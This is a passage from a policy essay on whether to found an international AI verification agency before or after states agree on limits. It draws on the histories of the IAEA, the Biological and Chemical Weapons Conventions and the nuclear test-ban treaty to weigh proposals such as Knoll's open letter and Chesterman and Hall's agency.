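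The main reason to found the institution early is that it may take longer to build than public alarm lasts. If a trusted body takes ten years to build and alarm lasts for two, governments that start when the alarm begins will finish eight years after it ends. Starting early makes sense even if nobody can predict the crisis, as long as there is a fair chance of one and missing the opportunity would be much worse than maintaining a half-idle agency.

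*An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter that Knoll published on 9 June, makes the point about speed most clearly. Knoll addressed it to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had ended an essay on self-improving AI by asking for verifiable ways to coordinate a global slowdown. The letter is one individual's proposal, and it asks Anthropic for money. Knoll drafted it with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model.

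Knoll regards verification as an engineering problem that people can solve quickly, but sees getting rival states to submit to a neutral institution as a problem of trust. Knoll says that getting states to submit has historically taken a decade, though the letter gives no examples. Knoll would therefore found an International AI Verification Agency now, and its first statutory task would be to commission the verification method it will later use. Like the IAEA, the agency would have its own statute and stand outside the UN proper, so its existence would not depend on the Security Council.

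To fund the agency, Knoll wants Anthropic to put about a billion dollars into escrow. The agency would receive the money only after a set number of other contributors had joined (Knoll leaves the number open), so Anthropic would not be acting alone. Companies that wanted to be recognised as legitimate frontier developers would also have to contribute.

Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose a more modest agency in their 6 July article, *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist in Southampton, both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. Their agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments train regulators, and give them somewhere to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license models.

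Chesterman and Hall think a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies could begin this work without a universal treaty and gain legitimacy over time. They name eight countries outside the Gulf that could provide the momentum: Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan and South Korea. Of the eight, only Germany and Singapore signed the Norway–Finland Call at its launch.

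Knoll's agency would eventually have inspection rights under a treaty, while Chesterman and Hall describe something closer to a service that states would want to use. Both proposals begin with membership, which is usually the easiest of the four acts of consent for states.

Chesterman and Hall also say that governments should use public concern about AI to build institutions before that concern fades. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, similarly expects that the major powers may seriously consider an agreement only for a limited time. But he also cites scholars who believe that states had to agree on the nuclear danger before they could found the IAEA. Hiroshima had made that danger obvious. Experts still disagree about whether and when AI will pose a comparable danger, so governments may find it hard to agree even to found an agency.

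### The nuclear agency, step by step

The IAEA is the obvious test, since it existed for more than a decade before most of its members accepted limits on nuclear weapons. David Fischer, a South African diplomat, helped negotiate its Statute and then worked for the agency until 1982. His *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), an official but fairly frank anniversary volume, traces the agency to a speech by President Eisenhower in December 1953. Eisenhower wanted the nuclear powers to give an agency fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb) to distribute for peaceful use. Eighty-one nations approved the Statute in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957.

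The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) required states that joined to provide only dues and whatever information they judged helpful. A state that obtained fuel or a reactor through the agency also had to promise not to put it to military use, and had to give inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they needed to check. Other states could choose whether to invite inspectors.

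Then, for several years, the agency inspected almost nothing. Nuclear fuel turned out to be plentiful, and the United States preferred to supply reactors directly and check on them itself. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* (1987) that the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". In 1958 the United States also agreed that Euratom, the nuclear community of six Western European states, would inspect American supplies to its members. The American governor on the IAEA's board had warned Washington that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The Soviet Union, which had mainly wanted to monitor West Germany, now had no reason to help the agency develop safeguards and sided with India and other critics of them.

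Canada and Japan tried to break the deadlock by asking the agency to safeguard a small Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the board agreed by 16 votes to two. General rules for small reactors followed in 1961. Under these rules, a state would admit inspectors to a particular reactor, but the terms reflected how nervous governments were. The agency had to give at least a week's notice, and the government could reject an inspector and choose his route through the country. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. The United States also let them practise on four of its own reactors.

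In June 1963 the Soviet ambassador told a startled board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer has no doubt that the main cause of this change was worry about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Relations with the United States had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and China, whose bomb programme the Soviet Union had helped, had become hostile. With both superpowers in favour, the agency completed a much better set of rules in 1965. These still covered only individual facilities and shipments. A government that accepted inspectors at one reactor, often because a foreign supplier insisted, could keep them out of another it had built for itself.

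The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required far more. States that renounced nuclear weapons under it also had to put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, and a committee of 48 states wrote the model for these comprehensive safeguards in about eight months. By then the International Atomic Energy Agency had agreements with 32 states and experience at dozens of reactors, and its staff had prepared a draft after a trial negotiation with Finland.

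In return, West Germany, Japan and other industrial states obtained substantial limits on inspection. Inspectors on routine visits would go only to agreed points in plants that the government had declared. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, calls these limits crucial, because in 1991 the world discovered that Iraq, which had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, had been running a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities.

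In response, the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts one declares much more, including uranium mines and factories that make parts for enrichment. It also lets inspectors visit at short notice, usually a day, and take samples that could reveal hidden work. The agency cannot impose the protocol, so forty years after its founding it had to ask each member for consent again. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Iran, which signed in 2003, has not ratified its protocol.

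Eisenhower's speech and the Norway–Finland Call are roughly comparable starting points, since each proposed an idea without binding anyone to it. The last column shows when an AI agency would reach the same stages if it followed the nuclear timetable.

| Stage | Nuclear date | Time since Eisenhower's speech | Same interval after the Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute in force | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | May 2030 |
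| First rules, for small reactors | January 1961 | 7 years 2 months | November 2033 |
| Fuller rules for individual facilities | September 1965 | 11 years 9 months | June 2038 |
| Comprehensive safeguards | April 1971 | 17 years 4 months | January 2044 |
| Additional Protocol | May 1997 | 43 years 5 months | February 2070 |

### How well the premises fit

Knoll's figure of a decade roughly matches the time the nuclear agency took to become useful, but founding it took under four years. Harack and colleagues estimate that workable verification of data centres is about five years away, given serious effort. An AI agency could therefore easily be founded before its verification method is ready, but it would need much longer to win the trust it needs to use that method.

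Euratom's record suggests that the IAEA's age had less to do with its slow start on safeguards than Knoll assumes. Euratom was just as new, but by late 1958 it was applying comprehensive safeguards while the IAEA had no system. Euratom's six members were allies and needed American fuel that came with conditions, whereas the IAEA's board included both sides of the Cold War. The IAEA's delays before 1963 look more like the result of political deadlock than of confidence growing slowly, and starting earlier would not necessarily have shortened them. A group of friendly governments could probably set up an AI inspectorate as quickly as Euratom set up its own, but it would not cover the rival states that most need inspecting.

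There is better evidence that familiarity matters to states. In the mid-1960s the United States decided to hand the inspection of its nuclear exports over to the IAEA. Every partner except Japan objected at first, because they knew the American inspectors and got on with them, while the agency might send someone from a hostile country. They gave way only because they still needed American supplies. States do seem to prefer inspectors they know, but in this case that preference worked against the new international body.

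A few years later the agency had become the familiar body, and it gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty what Fischer calls a "tested verification system". Without it, governments would have had to create an inspectorate as well as negotiate a treaty. They might have managed, perhaps by extending the American inspections or copying Euratom's, but it is hard to believe they would have done it in eight months. This is the best support in the nuclear record for founding an institution early.

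Fischer also noticed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance while things were going well and gave it more to do when they went badly, which fits the premise about crises. The discoveries in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol. Only five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions through the agency, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Both were fairly easy to accept because neither regulated how a state ran its reactors. The agency's members did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

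So an existing body can help governments use a crisis, but their quick agreements may cover only reporting and mutual aid. The AI incidents of 2026 have produced the Norway–Finland Call and voluntary promises from companies. If an agency had already been established, governments might have agreed to a binding duty to report such incidents, but a limit on training seems much less likely.

The largest weakness in the comparison is that the IAEA, though founded before its members accepted limits on their weapons, had the consent of the states that mattered from the start. Its Statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped to draft it and joined at the outset. The five states with the most advanced nuclear technology could also expect seats on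 the IAEA's board for as long as they kept their lead.

A similar clause for AI would have to name the United States and China, and might also name Britain, France and South Korea. None of those five signed the Norway–Finland Call at its launch. Whether a coalition should go ahead without the leading states is a separate dispute, and the IAEA offers little guidance on it because it never tried to proceed without them.

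The nuclear agency could also offer help with reactors, fuel and training, so states that wanted these had a reason to join that was unrelated to arms control. An AI agency would need a similar inducement but may not have one, since companies already sell access to their models almost everywhere.

### Objections

An institution with almost no work can fill its time with political disputes, as the IAEA did in its first years. Its board met six or seven times in 1958, for about a week each time, and argued over who should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. A French governor reportedly called the enterprise premature.

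Knoll replies that an AI agency would have a job from the first day, because it would commission its own verification method. That would give engineers a client and a deadline. But someone has to decide what the method should reveal about a data centre, which is among the most contentious questions in the subject. A divided board could spend years on it, as the IAEA's board did on the rules for inspectors. Chesterman and Hall have the better answer, which is to give the agency other work that members want. The IAEA survived its early years largely by providing technical assistance and promoting the use of radioisotopes, although its Statute mentioned neither by name.

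The institution could take on several tasks before states accept limits. On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattack and to keep a register of serious security incidents (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The staff could also start testing inspection methods. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools for possible use on AI. A friendly government could lend a site for the tests, as the United States once lent its reactors. One possible host is Finland, which has one of Europe's largest public supercomputers.

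Funding is a separate problem because, as Knoll admits, a frontier company would be paying for the body meant to check on it. Knoll compares this with complaints about the Gates Foundation's influence as a top funder of the World Health Organization. The escrow would keep Anthropic from being the sole founder, and compulsory contributions would keep any one company from dominating. But if all the contributors are frontier developers, the industry is still paying its own inspector. Knoll also offers contributors "a hand in writing the rules", which is roughly what people mean by capture. And a company could refuse to pay without consequence unless governments or customers cared about the standing it lost.

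Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a pay range for senior staff at frontier companies that starts at $500,000 a year. At that salary, 200 engineers would cost the agency $100 million a year. Knoll's $1 billion would cover their salaries for ten years if the agency spent it on nothing else. That is a useful start, but the agency would need regular income well before it was as old as the IAEA was when it adopted comprehensive safeguards.

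The IAEA charges most of its safeguards costs to its members, on a scale based on the UN's. Gifts go into a separate fund, and the full membership must approve how the board uses them. Funding an inspectorate this way is safer than relying on corporate seed money, although it doesn't make the agency independent of its largest payers. Fischer thinks the effectiveness of IAEA safeguards has depended largely on American initiative and support.

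An agency's founders may also give it the wrong mandate. The IAEA's Statute includes clauses on depots for fissile material and their guards because Eisenhower's plan required them, but that plan had been abandoned by the time the agency opened. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, leaves open how such a body should update its mandate as AI develops. An AI agency founded in 2027 to count training operations might be monitoring the wrong thing by 2030, because developers are rapidly reducing the computation they need.

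The IAEA's Statute could adapt because a few of its clauses were loosely worded. One lets the agency apply safeguards to any arrangement between states if the parties ask, so it could take on verification for the Non-Proliferation Treaty without amending the Statute. Another lets the board add to the list of materials that count as fissionable. Formal amendment is far slower because two-thirds of all members must accept a change. In 1999 members approved an amendment to enlarge the board, but too few have accepted it for it to take effect. Knoll recognizes the need for flexibility and would start by verifying computing while leaving room to add other things.

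However, later rules can narrow the inspection powers granted in a founding text. The IAEA Statute promised inspectors access at all times. Four years later the board's rules required a week's notice, and in 1971 the industrial states confined routine inspections to agreed points. Bringing reluctant states in early also lets them help write the inspection rules. India helped draft the Statute and won a phrase limiting the agency's powers to what was "relevant to the project". It also opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in a reactor called CIRUS. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from that reactor.

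An international network of national AI safety institutes already does some of the work. Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, launched it in May 2024, and its members first met that November, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Britain's institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). They compare ways of testing advanced models and met again in Seoul this year. A new agency could compete with them for the same few hundred experts.

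Knoll does not think the institutes can do the job, because no great power will let another's national institute verify it. The institutes also change with their governments. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and moved it away from "safety", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Later that year the institutes' network also dropped the word and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

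Chesterman and Hall would give the network a permanent home inside their agency. There is precedent for this, because the IAEA took its first safeguards from American bilateral agreements. *International AI Institutions* mentions another precedent, the UN's climate panel, which governments set up only after almost two decades of joint scientific assessments. But China is not a member of the network, so an agency that grew out of it would have the Americans' testing methods and very little Chinese trust. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, suggests linking the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. That could make the science more acceptable in Beijing, but a state that agrees on how to measure models is still a long way from letting foreigners test its own.

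The most worrying objection for supporters is that governments may found the body to avoid accepting limits. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, made a related complaint about the Norway–Finland Call, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, and the companies can carry on in the meantime. He would rather see the European Union and the United States enforce their existing laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

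In principle, governments can do both. The 400 scientists want developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while states work on formal oversight. But ministers have limited time and political capital, and holding a founding conference is much more pleasant than suing a national champion.

There is no clear sign that having the IAEA made governments less willing to negotiate limits, though its history cannot settle whether founding an agency early has that effect. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, while the agency was still working out how to inspect small reactors, but no one seriously expected it to stop them. The superpowers agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963 without waiting for the agency, and its early critics mostly complained that safeguards were too strict. AI may be different, since a company can point to an agency's evaluations as proof that AI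 is already being overseen.

### When the argument goes through

The case for founding the institution early is strongest if its first tasks are modest. Shared tests, incident reports and help for poorer regulators would be worth paying for even if no crisis ever came, so the founders would lose little if their guess about the future was wrong.

The case for founding an inspectorate early also requires that both leading states take part in the founding, or at least be likely to join before anyone asks the agency to judge them. Otherwise the agency will become familiar to everyone except the governments whose consent it was meant to make easier to win. At the end of 2026, the United States belongs to the network of institutes, while China belongs to neither the network nor the Call. Their bilateral dialogue is the only one of these arrangements that includes them both, and no international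 agency takes part in it.

The founders would also have to write a statute that lets later treaties add duties without amending it, and cover the running costs from members' dues. They should start practising verification at real data centres well before there is a treaty to verify. Comprehensive nuclear safeguards were worked out quickly in 1970 because inspectors had already spent eight years at reactors whose owners had individually agreed to admit them.

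Talks on limits would have to continue separately, preferably with deadlines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its first parties 180 days to begin negotiating safeguards and 18 months after that to finish. Many missed the deadline, but everyone could see that they had. A statute for an AI agency could set a date by which its members must vote on a first verification protocol. A middle course is for experts to build the inspection system while governments are still settling or ratifying the obligations, as test-ban scientists and preparatory commissions have done.

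Finally, the crisis would have to come late enough for the agency to be ready. On the nuclear timetable, a crisis in 2029 would come before enough states had ratified the statute, and one in 2032 would come before the agency had inspected anything. Governments could move much faster if Washington and Beijing wanted them to, since so much of the IAEA's delay came from the superpowers. Even a very young agency might be useful for an agreement like the one that followed Chernobyl, in which states promise to tell each other quickly when something has gone wrong.

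## Agreeing obligations first, and preparatory bodies as a middle course

The opposing argument is that governments should agree on a rule before they found a body to check it. Without a rule, inspectors have nothing to verify. The powers they need also depend on the rule, so governments cannot sensibly grant those powers until they have written it. And a government is more likely to admit inspectors who are checking a rule it helped to write. If this is right, it would be premature for a conference to found an AI agency in 2027.

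The powers an AI verification agency needs depend on the rule it verifies. If states agree only to report serious incidents to each other, the agency needs little more than a duty officer and a secure mailbox. If they agree not to release models that give substantial help with biological weapons, it needs evaluators who can test a model on its developer's premises. If they agree to cap training, it needs people who can count chips and find out what they have been used for. If governments founded the agency before choosing among these rules, it would have to guess whom to hire, and a leading state thinking of joining could reasonably want to know what access it would have to grant.

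The claim that there would be nothing to verify applies only to inspectors. It is therefore mostly irrelevant to Chesterman and Hall's modest agency, but it does apply to Knoll's, which would spend its first years working out how to check a limit that no government had accepted.

Putting obligations first also tends to attract people who already know which rule they want. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, calls an international ban on superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) the only solution. Someone that sure of the rule has little reason to spend years on an agency without one, but governments that still disagree about which capabilities matter may have more reason to do so.

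### A treaty that creates its own inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would forbid new training at a scale developers have already passed. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

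Article III of the version on the website If Anyone Builds It establishes the inspectorate, the International Superintelligence Agency. Its main technical divisions match duties set out elsewhere in the text. One tracks chips, another checks how owners use them, and a third deals with the limits on research. A council of 15, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, could approve a challenge inspection by simple majority, so no state could veto an inspection of itself. In the researchers' November report, the council starts with only the United States and China. The agency's head could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The agency could therefore revise an outdated limit far faster than the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, who took 27 months to list Novichok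 agents.

The treaty has to create its own agency because, as a footnote explains, none exists for AI, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty could give its inspections to the existing IAEA. This practical reason doesn't imply that obligations should come first, and the drafters might well have used an AI agency if one had existed in 2025. Their text is an example of writing the rule and the inspectorate together. It offers little evidence of what states would accept, because Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

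### Who has to go first

The order of steps also determines which state takes the risk while the others catch up. Disagreement over this badly damaged negotiations in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed an order in which the other went first.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made his negotiator, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. The plan proposed an international authority that would also license and inspect all nuclear projects it did not control itself. The Australian minister H. V. Evatt reported in a cable home, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control, with punishments, had been "agreed upon and put into effective operation".

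Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to outlaw the weapons at once. States would have three months to destroy their stocks and six months to pass laws punishing violations, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that week. He left control to a separate proposal.

The United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other state had any. Under Baruch's plan, it would have kept them while the Soviet Union opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners. Under Gromyko's plan, it would have given them up in return for a promise it could not check. Besides the order of inspection and disarmament, the two sides disagreed about who would judge violations. Baruch wanted to stop any state from using its Security Council veto to escape punishment, which the Soviet Union refused to accept.

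On 30 December the commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had enough votes to pass but lacked the agreement of the Soviet Union, which mattered most. More than three years into the talks, a speaker in the General Assembly was still complaining that the Soviet Union offered prohibition "without effective means of enforcing such prohibition", in the words of the United Nations record.

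There are two reasons to doubt that a better order would have saved the plan. First, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable, according to the introduction to University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. Second, the talks failed even after the Soviet Union proposed in January 1952 that prohibition and control should take effect simultaneously, which in principle settled the question of who went first. They failed partly because the Soviet Union wanted to restrict what the inspectors could do.

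With AI, agreeing obligations first may instead help the leader. An immediate ban in 1946 would have taken away the leader's weapons, but an immediate cap on training would leave existing models in use and so protect whichever country already had the best ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have drawn from the comparison, cites Boudreaux's warning that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. China could reasonably raise that objection to a cap the United States proposed while ahead. China might also dislike a rule that took effect only once inspectors were ready, because the delay would give the leader time to extend its lead.

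### A ban whose inspectors never came

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest test of agreeing the obligation first and leaving verification for later. Negotiators finished it quickly, partly because it included no inspections. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments chosen to keep the treaty's official documents, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

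By then the parties were trying to add verification. A group of experts reviewed possible methods in 1992 and 1993, and negotiations on a binding protocol began in January 1995. In spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, a new organisation would have visited some of them at random, and any party could have requested an investigation of suspicious activity.

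The United States rejected the text that July. Its negotiator said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. Redrafting would not help, because the Americans objected to the whole approach. The talks required consensus, so they stopped.

This counts against the idea that states accept inspectors more readily when they have written the rules themselves, since American diplomats had spent more than six years helping to write these. But a new president had taken office in January 2001, and some of the people who rejected the text had not negotiated it. Any long negotiation with an elected government carries the risk that the government will change before the talks end.

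Verification stayed off the agenda for two decades. In 2022 the parties set up a working group, which has since spent most of its time on the wording of a report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives a daily account of the group's August meeting in Geneva. By the end, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, at least informally, and had one more week of talks left, from 7 to 11 December. But the agreed paragraphs don't count unless every state accepts the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. Even if the report passes, its main step on verification would be to create another working group, 54 years after the convention opened for signature.

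CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. A ban without inspectors can discourage states from acquiring a weapon, especially if they have little use for it. Frontier AI fits this case poorly, because governments and companies very much want it.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The announcement surprised the other parties after years of tepid American statements on binding verification, and Russia called the idea "brilliant". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) argued that diplomats should worry less about the technology and use the political opening.

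The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a veteran observer of the Geneva meetings, describes what followed. The United States submitted no working paper. On 15 December it held a lunchtime event, and the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, said AI could improve the voluntary reports that states file each year, flag worrying research and help to screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. Eight months later, US delegates in Geneva were questioning the term "legally-binding".

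Better technology would not have made up for the missing consent. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime the parties have not agreed to, and could only analyse the information states already provide. According to the convention's support unit in 2025, 74 of the 113 states that filed annual reports kept them restricted. A system that used public reports alone would therefore examine only the 39 most open states. The review suggests a voluntary one-year pilot in which AI flags discrepancies and human analysts follow them up. This would be worth trying, but it would not give inspectors access to any laboratory.

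### One treaty for the rule and the inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines obligations and the means of verifying them in one treaty. It bans chemical weapons, obliges states to destroy any they have, creates the OPCW and sets out in a long annex how inspectors will check each kind of site. A state that ratifies it gives all four forms of consent at once: it joins the organisation, accepts the ban, admits inspectors and lets the other members judge its compliance.

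Governments began serious work on writing this in Geneva in 1980 and finished in 1992. In the later years, several held practice inspections at their own chemical plants, and negotiators learned from these what companies could tolerate.

In October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the convention, which started a 180-day countdown to entry into force. Neither the United States nor Russia, which had by far the largest stocks, was among the 65. The US Senate approved the convention after a hard fight, five days before it took effect, and Russia ratified it in November 1997. If the negotiators had required those two to ratify first, the Senate would have had no deadline and might easily have put off the vote.

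The convention now has 193 parties, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. It has also had serious failures, above all in Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its programme and went on using chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for agreeing the rule and the body together, but the conditions were unusually good. The Cold War had ended, and the two largest possessors had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their ageing stocks. Neither depended on chemical weapons for its security. Such agreements are also rare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear arms-control agreements since 1945 that require verification, the Convention and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which is now abandoned.

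### Twenty years of practice

Seismologists found a way to work on verification while governments were still far from a deal. In early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also had other differences, and that year they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

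In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War were to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data that could also reveal nuclear explosions. Their mandate did not let them assess whether such a system would be good enough to verify a ban. That restriction was probably why governments let the group continue through the worst years of the early 1980s.

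The group tested its designs on real data. For two months in 1984, more than 30 countries exchanged basic measurements over the communications network used by weather services. In 1991 they repeated the exercise with full recordings of seismic waves. A third trial began in January 1995, with a prototype data centre near Washington that ran continuously.

By then governments were negotiating a treaty. They had started in January 1994 and had a text by August 1996, which is very fast for a treaty with this much verification. Much of its monitoring system came from the group's work, which saved negotiators time once their governments wanted an agreement. Governments came to want one because nuclear testing had become harder to justify after the Cold War and Russia and the United States had both stopped testing, not because of the trials.

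The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty then stalled because it cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. All 44 had nuclear reactors, and negotiators chose them to prevent a ban that bound everyone except the countries most likely to test. India resented being on the list and blocked the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. The treaty still needed India's ratification, however, and nine of the 44 ratifications are now missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its 2000 ratification in 2023.

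The monitoring network exists even though the treaty is not in force. In November 1996 the signatories established a preparatory commission, a temporary body that builds a treaty's inspection system before the treaty takes effect. The commission, based in Vienna, has finished about 300 of 337 planned stations and laboratories, and its network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. However, it cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty enters into force.

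The chemical weapons treaty also had a preparatory commission, which worked in The Hague from 1993 to 1997. It wrote manuals and trained inspectors, who made their first visits in June 1997, little more than a month after the convention took effect. The test-ban treaty's commission has done similar work but has remained temporary for thirty years, because any one of nine governments can stop the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

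### What each step asks of a state

A joint technical trial requires none of the four acts. A government can let its scientists take part without a parliamentary vote, decide which sites or data to offer, and withdraw at any time. At most, it gives other countries' experts small, temporary access of its own choosing.

Joining a preparatory commission is closer to joining an organisation. A state signs the treaty, pays its share and takes part in decisions. If it hosts a monitoring station, it also agrees to let the commission's staff inspect and certify the equipment. The state has not accepted the treaty's obligations beyond the limited duty that comes with signing. The commission in Vienna sends data and analysis to the signatories and leaves any judgement to them.

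Provisional application requires much more of a state, which takes on obligations straight away, along with any inspections the parties agree to start early. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, it agreed to apply the convention provisionally. The first international team reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before Syria was formally bound. States can therefore move very fast when they have to. But a state can usually end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party, and an American president who used it for an AI treaty could antagonise the senators whose votes were needed to approve the treaty.

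### What an American–Chinese trial could test

Daley would like an AI counterpart to the Group of Scientific Experts that works in short cycles, because AI is developing too quickly for a twenty-year process. It could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would test what each monitoring system can detect, how quickly it gives a warning and what else it reveals.

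A first exercise could avoid secrets. American and Chinese evaluators could each test the same open-weight model, whose weights are already public, for the same dangerous capability. If they got very different results, both governments would learn that they could not yet base a capability threshold on those tests.

A harder exercise would need two ordinary data centres, one in each country, that do no military work. The hosts would run permitted jobs and staged violations, such as one large training run disguised as many small ones. The visiting team would get only the records that a treaty might provide and would have to identify the jobs that broke the rule. A second team would use the same records to try to learn things it should not, such as how often the company trains new models.

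If the visitors caught all of 20 staged violations, they could be 95% confident only that the true detection rate was at least about 86%, since a system with that rate would catch all 20 about one time in 20. To show a rate of 99% with the same confidence, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

False alarms might cause more trouble than missed violations. Suppose companies declare 1,000 large training runs a year and one breaks the rule. A system that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of lawful runs would raise about 21 alarms a year, and each would have only about a 4% chance of being real. These figures are invented, but the problem is common when violations are rare. A trial could measure both error rates, but governments would still have to decide whether to accuse a rival, demand an inspection or do nothing after a single alarm.

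How much doubt to accept is the same kind of question as whether to have three inspections or seven. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley notes that politicians decide this, and sometimes exploit the doubt. For example, a country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Both sides of the test ban debate had technical arguments, but opponents stressed this possibility, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. For AI, Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test, have independent groups repeat the work, and publish the uncertainty in the results without publishing instructions for evasion. This would make it harder to invent a new technical objection each time a deal came close.

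A trial at declared data centres would also provide no evidence about undeclared ones. Its findings would become outdated because developers keep changing how they train models, whereas rock carries seismic waves much as it did in 1976. A monitoring system that worked in 2027 might miss a dangerous training run in 2029.

Still, the two leading states might agree to a trial. At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. He could support a trial without changing his mind, since it would create no central authority. The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing would be an obvious place to arrange one.

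### While existing law goes unenforced

None of this answers the objection of Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, who would rather governments enforce existing laws than spend years on a treaty. He also thinks politicians have misunderstood the problem, which is that they are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself (cash.ch reported his remarks).

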